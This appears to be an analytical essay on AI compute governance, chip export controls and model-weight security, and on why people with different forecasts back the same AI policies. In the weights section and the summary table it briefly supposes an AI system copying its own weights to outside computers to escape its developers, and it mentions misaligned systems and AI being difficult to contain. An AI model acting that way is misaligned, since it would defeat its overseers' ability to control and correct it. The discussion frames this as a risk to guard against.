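5. Training dangerous AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor.
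6. Governments should therefore put all large clusters of chips under monitoring.

Scher and colleagues think the danger is much greater than 10 percent, but they repeatedly say that 10 percent would be enough to justify their treaty. Under the threshold model, then, supporting the treaty does not imply near-certainty about doom. They also point out that a halt would reduce the risks of war, mass unemployment and misuse, so people who do not worry about misaligned AI might support it.

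The premise about chips will not stay true by itself, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The largest cluster that inspectors can safely ignore shrinks at the same rate, so a limit that starts at 16 H100s has to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. For this reason the treaty also bans research that would make AI more capable. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research, and they hope the ban can be narrow, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work.

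MIRI's plan also includes export controls, but they apply to countries that refuse to join. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips, chip factories and cloud services could restrain the holdouts. China would be a founding member and jointly run the system. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but that loss would defeat the purpose of the policy Amodei argues for.

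### Slowing down until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how an AI race might end in disaster, but *AI 2040* is "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its main scenario, Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, thinks humans will more likely than not lose control of AI if companies keep racing, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

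According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and everyone pauses new training runs while negotiators work out a permanent system. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments then order chipmakers to supply only licensed customers. The governments also trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies then resume training under a limit on capabilities that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts, and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment before anyone builds something smarter.

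The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. The argument for controlling chips is therefore:

1. A race to superintelligence would probably end with humans losing control of AI, or with a few people holding extreme power.
2. The United States and China would each prefer a slowdown to a race, provided that neither could cheat.
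3. Inspectors can find nearly all the chips, and a secret project with the remainder would be slow.
4. Researchers and governments can use an extra decade to make superintelligence much safer.
5. The two governments should therefore take joint control of the chip supply.

Plan A and MIRI's treaty would both send inspectors into American and Chinese data centres, but they are designed for slowdowns of different lengths. Scher and colleagues want one that could continue for decades. The AI Futures Project expects any deal to break down eventually, as the nuclear deal with Iran did, so it wants to make good use of the time before then. The group also describes a longer halt called Plan S, which Kokotajlo says "might even be better than Plan A". A contributor to the project prefers what he calls Plan A*, under which governments would hold down the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. He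 thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

### Deterrence and non-proliferation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a different strategy in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rival powers to deter each other from seeking sole control of a superintelligence. If one country seemed close, others would sabotage its project, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

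Deterrence doesn't work on terrorists, who have no data centres to lose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to track high-end chips much as they track fissile material:

1. Terrorists or rogue states could use advanced AI to kill very large numbers of people.
2. To do so they would need many high-end chips, or a copy of a powerful model.
3. Governments can keep track of chips well enough to stop large numbers from reaching such groups.
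4. Governments should therefore monitor shipments, keep inventories and require chips to report their location.

In this argument, China is mainly a country that shares the United States' interest in stopping terrorists. The strategy also recommends, in a section on competitiveness, that the United States make more of its own chips, but the argument about terrorists would work equally well if China were ahead. By itself, that argument gives no reason to refuse chips to a law-abiding Chinese company, as long as the chips stay where they should.

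### Giving regulators sight of large projects

A government might also want to track compute simply to know what is going on. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute suits this purpose because large amounts are easy to detect and measure, and possible to withhold. Like MIRI, they also point to the small number of suppliers. TSMC alone manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The argument is:

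1. The AI systems that most need oversight take far more compute to train than others do.
2. Officials can find out who is using that much compute.
3. They cannot make sensible rules for projects they don't know about.
4. Governments should therefore require the largest users, or the cloud companies that serve them, to report what they are doing.

This argument requires the fewest assumptions of any argument for compute governance. A person could accept it without expecting superintelligence, fearing China or wanting anyone to slow down. It also justifies the least intervention, since a reporting requirement doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues themselves warn that compute governance could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they advise governments to leave small users alone.

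Much the same equipment can serve several of these arguments. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes three kinds of check: where a chip is, who is using it and what for. It recommends these checks for enforcing export controls and selects methods that governments could introduce in about a year. Someone who wants to keep chips out of China mostly needs to know where they are and who has them. Treaty inspectors also need to know what the chips are used for, because using a chip in a declared American data centre for a forbidden training run would break MIRI's rules.

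### Why people oppose chip controls

Some opponents want the United States to lead and think controls will have the opposite effect. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, objects to adding chip restrictions to the defence bill because they would harm the American chip industry. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) say American pressure could speed up China's shift to domestic chips. The Global Times is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in discouraging controls, but the Brookings commentary also doubted that controls hold China back much.

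The Trump administration has also pursued leadership by exporting more AI technology. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the administration's policy of exporting the American "AI technology stack", meaning chips and the models and software that run on them, through deals with countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The administration hopes that countries that build on American technology will stay close to the United States. CSET warns that without proper oversight the result could be "technically American, but strategically unaligned". A supporter of these exports may agree with Amodei about the value of an American lead and disagree only about how to keep it.

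Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the aim of restricting access. They set out their view in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and have since written a joint essay with the authors of *AI 2027*. Their argument against non-proliferation runs roughly as follows:

1. Knowledge of how to build AI is widespread, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling.
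2. Governments could therefore keep AI from determined people only with increasingly intrusive controls.
3. Such controls would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, which would concentrate power and make society more fragile if one of them failed.
4. Society can defend itself against misuse in other ways, for example by using AI to find and fix faults in software.
5. Governments should therefore spend their effort on resilience.

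MIRI accepts the first two premises. Scher and colleagues argue that because AI is getting cheaper, governments have to restrict research soon, before ordinary computers become dangerous. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about defence. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology, perhaps a biological weapon, to be catastrophic and too hard to defend against, while Narayanan and Kapoor think powerful AI will spread through society slowly enough for defences to keep up. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a leak of capable AI is manageable, and a monopoly on it may be worse.

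People who fear concentrated power have their own reason to object, because a government that knows where every large cluster is, monitors all large training runs and keeps track of researchers could abuse this knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit this, but reply that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave control of superintelligence to between one and ten people. That reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone else would see the proposal as a surveillance system built to prevent something that may never happen.

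Others argue that chip controls are too weak. One commenter on *AI 2040* estimates a 98 percent chance that humanity will go extinct or lose any real control over the future if AI companies carry on as they are. He expects someone will eventually work out how to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, so he wants governments to restrict the spread of research, and would rather ban it altogether. He does not object to limiting chips, but he thinks a plan that relies on doing so "falls short". A reader who knew only that he had criticised Plan A might think he was optimistic about AI.

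### Protecting weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers that a company could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers that a company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
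| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those same agencies |

The AI Futures Project still used this scale in July 2026. The levels matter because the amount of protection weights need depends on the reason for protecting them.

The most demanding reason is theft by a rival state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which considers how the United States might run a government-backed effort to build superintelligence, makes the case:

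1. Superintelligence will be decisive for military power.
2. China will try hard to steal it or to compromise the systems that run it.
3. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it.
4. Good security takes years to build and "can't be bolted on later".
5. The United States should therefore secure its data centres from the start.

The proposal would combine this security with operations to disrupt similar projects in other countries. It would also involve the government. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), RAND found that companies may be unable to stop theft by well-resourced states without government help. Chip controls make such theft less useful, because a country that steals a very large model still needs many chips to run it for more than a few users.

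Protection against criminals and terrorists is the second half of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's case for non-proliferation. The argument is:

1. A sufficiently capable model could help its users commit mass murder or cripple essential services.
2. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove that training.
3. Nobody can recall a stolen copy.
4. Developers should therefore keep the weights of such models secure.

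Level SL3 might be enough here, unless a state steals the weights and passes them on. But the argument applies only to models more dangerous than those whose weights are already public. If a company's rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, criminals can use those instead of stealing the company's.

Some people also want strong security because a capable AI system might try to copy its own weights to computers that its developers don't control.

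### Openness about everything but the weights

The AI Futures Project wants to protect weights in order to keep its slowdown enforceable. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, contains an argument of this form:

1. A slowdown lasts only as long as secret projects stay far behind the declared ones.
2. A secret project that obtained the weights of a leading model would catch up quickly.
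3. Each government will try to steal the other's weights if it can.
4. Any agreement should therefore include security good enough to stop a state.

The supplement treats a leak as serious but "not necessarily fatal", and says protection will probably become necessary once AI matches the best human experts.

Kokotajlo told the news site Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can "check the AI company's homework". Under what the group calls total research transparency, the public could see the algorithms, the code and the records of experiments. Anyone could also buy computing time inside the research data centres and run tests on unfinished models. A small part of the other material, including some of the training data, would also stay inside with the weights.

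Data would leave a research centre through a channel limited to about one megabyte per second, and everything sent through it would also appear in a public database. At that rate, a model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take nearly four months to copy out. Astral Codex Ten says it would take decades, but that would require a model at least sixty times as large. Even four months would give other people a good chance to notice the copying.

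The AI Futures Project compared total transparency with two more secretive policies. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a secure boundary, and only approved reports would reach the public. Under "algorithmic security", researchers would live on site and could not communicate with outsiders. The group very roughly estimates that about 67 percent of new algorithms would leak to secret projects under total transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. It still prefers total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Officials who could consult only the companies they regulate would get biased advice, and a company could secretly train its AI to serve its own interests. Publishing algorithms would also give companies less reason to race, since competitors would immediately have access to any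 discovery.

This is quite different from protecting weights for commercial reasons, where the argument is:

1. Developers spend enormous sums on training a model.
2. They can recover the money only if competitors can't use the model without paying.
3. Developers should therefore protect the weights, along with the methods that produced them.

A company that reasons this way would want to keep its algorithms as secret as its weights. It would also worry about distillation, in which competitors copy a model without stealing anything, by training their own models on its answers. IFP recommends that several government agencies help industry resist distillation. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to dislike total transparency, because better algorithms are their main advantage over competitors. A company and the AI Futures Project could thus sign the same statement on protecting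 weights but disagree about whether almost all of the company's other documents should be secret.

### Why people oppose keeping weights secret

The most direct opponents think that developers should publish weights. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made this case in July 2024, when the company was releasing the weights of its leading models:

1. Foreign spies can steal American models anyway.
2. Secrecy therefore mainly keeps the models from start-ups, universities and small countries.
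3. When many people can examine a model, they find and fix more of its faults.
4. American companies should therefore publish their models.

Supporters of strong security use a premise close to the first one. Both sides believed that companies were easy to steal from, but they disagreed about whether anyone could change that at a reasonable cost. A person can also favour open weights without any view about spies, for example because they think businesses should be free to adapt the tools they depend on.

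Fear of concentrated power leads some people to oppose secrecy and others to modify it. Whoever holds the only copies of the best AI may become very powerful, and good security keeps anyone else from getting one. The AI Futures Project shares this fear. It proposes letting several companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, and publishing how each model was trained so that nobody can hide a secret loyalty in it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of the evaluation group METR, notes that under Plan A even AI researchers would have no direct access to the weights. The staff member is working on a more limited system of outside audits, but thinks that anything less than full transparency would make powerful AI harder to trust. Advocates of open weights could answer that publishing how a model was trained doesn't give anyone else the model. The supplement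 itself notes that in a crisis the real power lies with the company or government that runs the AI.

One commenter on *AI 2040* objects to Plan A's openness, fearing that people could use the published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. Protecting the newest weights would then achieve much less. The critic who wants to restrict research would limit advanced knowledge to people with security clearances and permanently station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter asked him what would happen if the two governments then learned of a very efficient algorithm, since either could secretly use it to build superintelligence. He answered that this would still be very bad news, but that any delay is worth having. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness but argues that the deal has detailed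 rules for seeing what everyone is doing and no procedure for deciding what to allow.

### Premises and design details

Supporters of the same policy often want different versions of it. The table gives the premise each argument most depends on and the kind of policy that would suit someone who accepted only that argument. Many authors accept several of these arguments and have to compromise.

| Argument | Premise it cannot do without | Whom it restricts | For how long | Who may inspect | After a treaty |
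|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: national advantage | A rival's lead would be very harmful | Rival countries | As long as the rivalry lasts | The leading country | Export controls stay unless the treaty protects the lead |
| Chips: time for safety | The leader will spend its lead on safety | Rival countries | Until the leader has managed the risks | The leading country | It can trade controls for a verified slowdown |
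| Chips: verified halt | The risk of building superintelligence now is unacceptable | Everyone | Until alignment is solved, perhaps decades | Each member, in the others' data centres | Export controls apply only to non-members |
| Chips: verified slowdown | Extra time makes superintelligence much safer | Everyone, under a rising limit | Until about 2040 | Both governments, with public records | Training resumes under joint rules |
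| Chips: non-proliferation | Terrorists need many chips to do great harm | Terrorists and rogue states | Indefinitely | Exporting countries | Rivals share tracking data |
| Chips: sight for regulators | Risky projects use unusual amounts of compute | The largest users, who must report | While that remains true | National regulators | Reports help to verify compliance |
| Weights: theft by a rival | A copy would give the rival a dangerous advantage | Foreign spies and staff with access | As long as the rivalry lasts | The developer's own government | Foreign inspectors remain a security risk |
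| Weights: criminal misuse | No equally dangerous model is public | Everyone outside the developer | Until defences catch up | Regulators or outside auditors | All members must protect dangerous models |
| Weights: self-copying AI | An AI might try to escape and could succeed | The AI system | Until developers can trust it | Independent safety experts | Protection stays |
| Weights: enforceable slowdown | A copy would greatly help a secret project | Secret projects | As long as the agreement lasts | Both governments, without copying the weights | Protection is one of the terms |
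| Weights: commercial secrecy | Profits depend on exclusive access | Competitors | Until the model is obsolete | As few outsiders as possible | The company resists publishing its algorithms |

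## What people say when asked why they back a shared recommendation

Reconstructing an argument can identify premises that could support a policy, but someone has to ask the policy's supporters which ones they believe. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) put this question to people who had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on existential risk. In the letter, released in March 2023, FLI called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 50,000 people signed in under two months, but the public heard the opinions of only a few, such as Elon Musk and FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark.

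Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did the study for a course. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 people, and others filled in a questionnaire that asked separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

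### Signing without expecting a pause

Almost none of these people had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, neither expected nor hoped for one, and doubted that any other signatory expected it. Some did not agree with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI was asking for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons. Others liked the idea of a pause, including the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, who thought it would be "particularly wise" to step back and give everyone a chance to breathe.

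Most of them signed to get somebody's attention. Reiner thought the letter would give companies cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, who studies the ethics of robots, wanted to reach regulators because he thought they, unlike a thousand signatures, could make a difference. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models more reliable, would have been happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed.

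These answers make sense once signing a letter is treated as a different act from adopting the policy in it. Signing is worthwhile if

(change in the chance of a pause × value of a pause) + value of the publicity > 0

Suppose a signatory thinks a pause would do some harm, scored at −10, but expects the letter to raise the chance of one by only 1 percentage point. If the publicity is worth 5, signing scores 0.01 × (−10) + 5 = 4.9, so this person signs a call for a pause despite opposing one. In the models in earlier sections, people recommend what they think best, so a recommendation at least reveals which policy its author prefers, but a signature on an open letter may not reveal even that.

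Extinction was not the main concern either, and a large majority did not expect the kind of apocalypse described in parts of the letter. They had many other worries and wanted an equally wide range of rules.

| Signatory | Worries | Preferred rules |
|---|---|---|
| James Koppel, software researcher | Extinction | No AI more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning | Products released without careful engineering, propaganda | Strong rules for industry that leave research alone |
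| Benjamin Rosman, computer scientist | Fraud, toxic chemicals, mass unemployment | Oversight committees, and no public access to the largest models |
| Alan Winfield, robot ethicist | Hasty engineering, exploited workers, energy use | Safety regulation, as in aviation |
| Alessandro Perilli, former executive | Lost jobs, political and cultural bias in chatbots | Scrutiny of training data, with companies free to carry on |

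Koppel argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Under that rule, someone who put the chance at 2 percent would reach the same conclusion as someone who put it at 90, though Koppel told Struckman and Kupiec that he himself was extremely worried.

All the signatories who responded thought AI development was moving too fast, and none would leave it entirely to the free market. A reader who inferred only these two views from their signatures would have been right.

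It is hard to say how far this applies to the other 50,000 signatories. FLI had personally invited many of the early signatories, Struckman and Kupiec emailed an unusually large number of people at MIT, and about three-quarters of those they emailed did not contribute. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May. By then the letter had attracted a great deal of publicity but had not led to a pause, so some signatories may have decided in hindsight that they had wanted publicity. One person quoted at length, a former Microsoft vice-president, had not signed the letter. Struckman and Kupiec also attribute most worries to "many" or "several" signatories without giving counts. The study is good evidence that people sign for reasons very different from those in the letter, but it does not reliably show how many do.

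### One list of policies from two views of the future

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025, began as a search for disagreement. At a CSET workshop that July, Kapoor, the *AI 2027* author Thomas Larsen and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then wrote a first draft, drawing on conversations with all of the essay's authors at this and other events. Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors (Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland) rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

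They still disagreed widely about the longer term. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland thought it more likely than not that companies would automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and thought people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. Yet the two sides agreed on a list of policies. The table shows the main ones, with the reasons they gave.

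| Policy | Shared reason | Reasons or expectations that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in alignment research | Current AI systems are misaligned, often in ways that tests miss | The *AI 2027* authors think alignment is essential because other controls will fail on superhuman AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it helps, but that other controls can do much of the work |
| Keep AI from controlling critical systems | A misaligned system with enough power could cause a catastrophe | The *AI 2027* authors might hand over important decisions once developers can rigorously show that an AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the job of controlling AI |
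| Require transparency, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers | Oversight depends on information from inside the companies | None given |
| Build expertise in government | Officials need to understand AI, test models and coordinate defences | None given |
| Watch for secret, rapid self-improvement | Secrecy would prevent oversight and coordination | The *AI 2027* authors expect self-improvement to cause an explosion in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, to slow it down |

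People's reasons differ most on alignment research. *AI 2027* suggests that everything may eventually depend on it, because people probably couldn't contain an AI much cleverer than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as one safeguard among several. Both sides can agree that governments and companies should "invest" in it because the word leaves the amount open, but *AI 2027* would presumably support a much larger amount.

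The two sides also want to monitor AI self-improvement for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Monitoring would therefore give them evidence about their theory. *AI 2027* already predicts self-improvement and supports monitoring mainly as a way to get warning of it.

The authors say transparency would be beneficial under a variety of worldviews, even if AI never improves itself and never matches people at everything. A recommendation is called robust when a person judges it good under each of the rival views of the future, not only their own. The transparency recommendation is robust in this sense, whereas Hawk and Dove's support for chip controls depended on their having different forecasts. If Narayanan came to share Kokotajlo's forecast, he would have no reason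 to drop audits and might want more of them. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about a person's timelines from their support for audits.

Some of the authors' shared forecasts are already out of date. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems were producing major original results in mathematics by the autumn of 2026. They also thought that automating parts of AI research would speed it up, but not dramatically, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account of much faster progress since the summer. They were right to expect AI to outscore experts on most existing benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, but AI systems largely solved many of those tests before the suggested dates of 2027 or 2028.

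Another shared forecast was that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely", and Kokotajlo has since changed his mind. This is no reason to drop the policies, which the authors chose because they seemed sensible whichever side was right.

The essay is biased towards agreement, because its authors set out to write down what they had in common, and each could remove a reason that he didn't accept. They also left out chip controls and weight security, which would have shown more disagreement because Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting access to AI. The failed search at the workshop is better evidence of real agreement, because the participants were looking for disagreement, but it concerned forecasts for the next few years and only three of the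 authors took part.

### Different odds and similar advice

A year later Kokotajlo discussed his forecasts with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that the two agreed about much more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance that, before 2029, an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it at over 50 percent and Erdil at around 20 percent.

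Erdil traced the difference to the idea of a software-only singularity. On this theory, AI systems find ways to do more research with a fixed supply of chips and data, and that research produces better AI, which finds further improvements. The loop continues long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil didn't think there was enough evidence to be confident of this. Kokotajlo thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expected weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

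Patel reports that both men thought their probabilities were not hugely different. They thought either figure was high enough that the world needed a realistic plan for superintelligence, and that it didn't have one. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it was going to need a global treaty.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about when to pause, with Erdil thinking it was too early. The episode's subtitle quotes one argument for waiting, that people "still won't understand what's at stake" if a pause comes now. This argument is about timing and public opinion, so someone could accept it and still share Kokotajlo's forecast.

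Four days later, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, explained its own recommendation in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two governments could then negotiate a long slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. For the AI Futures Project, at least, the advice not to antagonise China therefore applies only while a deal is still possible.

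The forecasts alone may not explain the disagreement over a pause. Patel describes a second crux, about how well future AI systems would treat people and whether it matters that present ones mostly seem nice. Differences on both questions could compound. Take 50 percent as Kokotajlo's chance of an explosion and 20 percent as Erdil's, and suppose, with invented figures, that Kokotajlo gives an explosion a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster and Erdil gives it 30 percent. The overall chance of disaster is then 30 percent for Kokotajlo and 6 percent for Erdil.

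If a pause is justified only when the overall chance of disaster is above 10 percent, the two will disagree about pausing. They will agree about a less drastic measure, such as drawing up a plan, if it is justified at 1 percent. Suppose Erdil keeps his timelines but accepts the 60 percent figure. His estimate of the overall chance of disaster rises to 12 percent, so he supports the pause too. With these numbers, evidence about how AI treats people would settle the disagreement even if the two never agreed on when superintelligence will arrive.

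The conversation also shows why it helps to check a description of someone's beliefs with them. Patel opened by saying that Kokotajlo thought AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo immediately replied that he didn't expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years, and that his prediction was about losing control if the companies did not slow down. Patel made this mistake even though he knows Kokotajlo's work well and had interviewed him before, so a reader with only a list of Kokotajlo's policies could easily make it too.

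Two people on a podcast are a very small sample, and the host chose them. The list of agreements is Patel's summary, whereas the *Asterisk* writers went through every line of theirs. The podcast best supports the narrow point that a person can give superintelligence by 2029 only a one-in-five chance and still think the world urgently needs a plan for it.

### A coalition against one company

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The Center for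 AI Safety (CAIS) led the effort, and the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

The signatories included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and the founders of several groups that campaign for a pause. They also included Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes accelerationists as people who want AI built as fast as possible. Hendrycks told reporters that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". He said they all recognised the danger of a company that equated its own dominance with the greater good.

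The signatories ask readers only to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, and do not propose a law, a pause or a limit on training. People with different beliefs can also accept much of the wording. In the first sentence, the signatories assert only that Anthropic warns of disaster and builds the technology anyway. Someone who thinks the warnings are exaggerated can agree with that and object to the hypocrisy, although the word "reckless" later in the text better fits the view that the danger is real.

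People with opposing views on regulation could likewise both describe Anthropic's lobbying as self-serving. According to Constantin, CAIS accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. An accelerationist could make nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors.

The form for signing the statement has fields for a name, an email address, a title and an affiliation, but not for a reason. Some signatories have explained their views elsewhere. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted the next day under the username So8res (2026), Soares wrote that the leaders of AI companies admit there is a sizeable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He was not sure whether building the technology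 could be right in those circumstances, but he was sure that anyone who built it had a duty to do everything possible to change them. He thought Anthropic had failed in that duty.

Soares argued from beliefs that Anthropic's leaders profess, so readers can't assume he holds every premise in the article. Someone who thought the danger was small could accuse them of the same inconsistency. Soares's work at MIRI leaves little doubt about what he believes, but that evidence comes from outside both the article and the statement.

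Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, also signed. Two weeks earlier, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he had argued that a leading company should stop its research on making AI more capable and move the staff to alignment and products. The company could resume the research if others did not follow. He did not give this as a reason for signing the statement, but it shows what he would like a company such as Anthropic to do. Hendrycks, Soares and Irving all work on AI safety, so we can't infer from their writings why Verdon signed.

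Anthropic had defended its lobbying a month before the statement appeared, after someone leaked its draft of a federal AI safety bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, as saying that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language at policymakers' request. He added that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some of the company's ideas about slowing development were too new to include. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it is asking for, even if it might ideally prefer something else.

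On 30 November, in a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei restated Anthropic's broader position that pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first and because its benefits are great. He also believed it was possible to build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If Anthropic did stop, Irving would have most of what he asked for, while an accelerationist who had signed the same statement would presumably be disappointed.

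## What agreement on a policy is worth when the reasons differ

When accelerationists and campaigners for a pause sign the same statement, a legislator can reasonably treat their agreement as evidence that the statement is right only if the signatories' reasons are compatible.

When people support the same policy but have different forecasts, their agreement can be robust, compatible or contradictory. It is robust if every supporter would still want the policy after adopting any other supporter's forecast. It is compatible if it isn't robust but there is some forecast under which all the supporters would want the policy. It is contradictory if no such forecast exists, so at least one supporter would drop out whichever forecast they all came to share.

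The 2025 joint essay's call for transparency is a robust agreement, and Hawk and Dove's support for chip controls is a contradictory one. To illustrate a compatible agreement, suppose two advisers want strict security for model weights, even though it causes delays that each scores at −2 points. Spycatcher worries only about theft by a foreign state, and Jailer only about an AI system copying itself to outside computers. Security is worth 10 points to each if the threat they worry about is real. Spycatcher gives theft a 50 percent chance and self-copying 5 percent, while Jailer reverses those figures. Both therefore score the policy at 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.

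If Jailer adopted Spycatcher's forecast, Jailer's score for the policy would fall to 0.05 × 10 − 2 = −1.5, so the agreement isn't robust. But both threats could be real, and if the advisers gave each threat a 50 percent chance, each adviser would still score the policy at 3. If each adviser cared about both threats, either forecast would persuade them both, and the agreement would be robust.

### Mongin's bridge

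Economists usually accept the Pareto principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin rejected the principle for cases of spurious unanimity, his term for when people agree on a choice for different reasons.

He imagined a poor country, L, with old crafts, gentle farming and a peaceful way of life. Across a river is T, which has grown rich quickly at the expense of its traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the people of L want one. Some of them think the bridge will bring a flood of goods and people from T, and hope this will sweep away L's backward ways. The rest think L is too small to interest T's businesses, so the bridge will just make life a little easier without disturbing the traditions they love. Everyone wants the bridge. Mongin's argument that this gives the organisation no reason to build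 it runs roughly as follows:

1. An observer who ranks one option above another should have a reason for doing so.
2. The fact that people prefer an option is not, by itself, such a reason.
3. The observer may consider only people's preferences and their reasons for them.
4. When people's reasons conflict, the observer has no rule for choosing between them.
5. Agreement based on conflicting reasons therefore gives the observer no reason to favour the option.

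Mongin supports the second premise by pointing out that a preference may be just a taste, and that people may not have thought about everything a bridge would change. One could reply that people are entitled to what they want, whatever their reasons. Mongin partly allows for this by treating democratic sovereignty as a separate principle. A unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate even if the voters had ulterior motives. A legislature full of Hawks and Doves can therefore pass a binding law on chips, but the size of the majority isn't evidence that the law will work.

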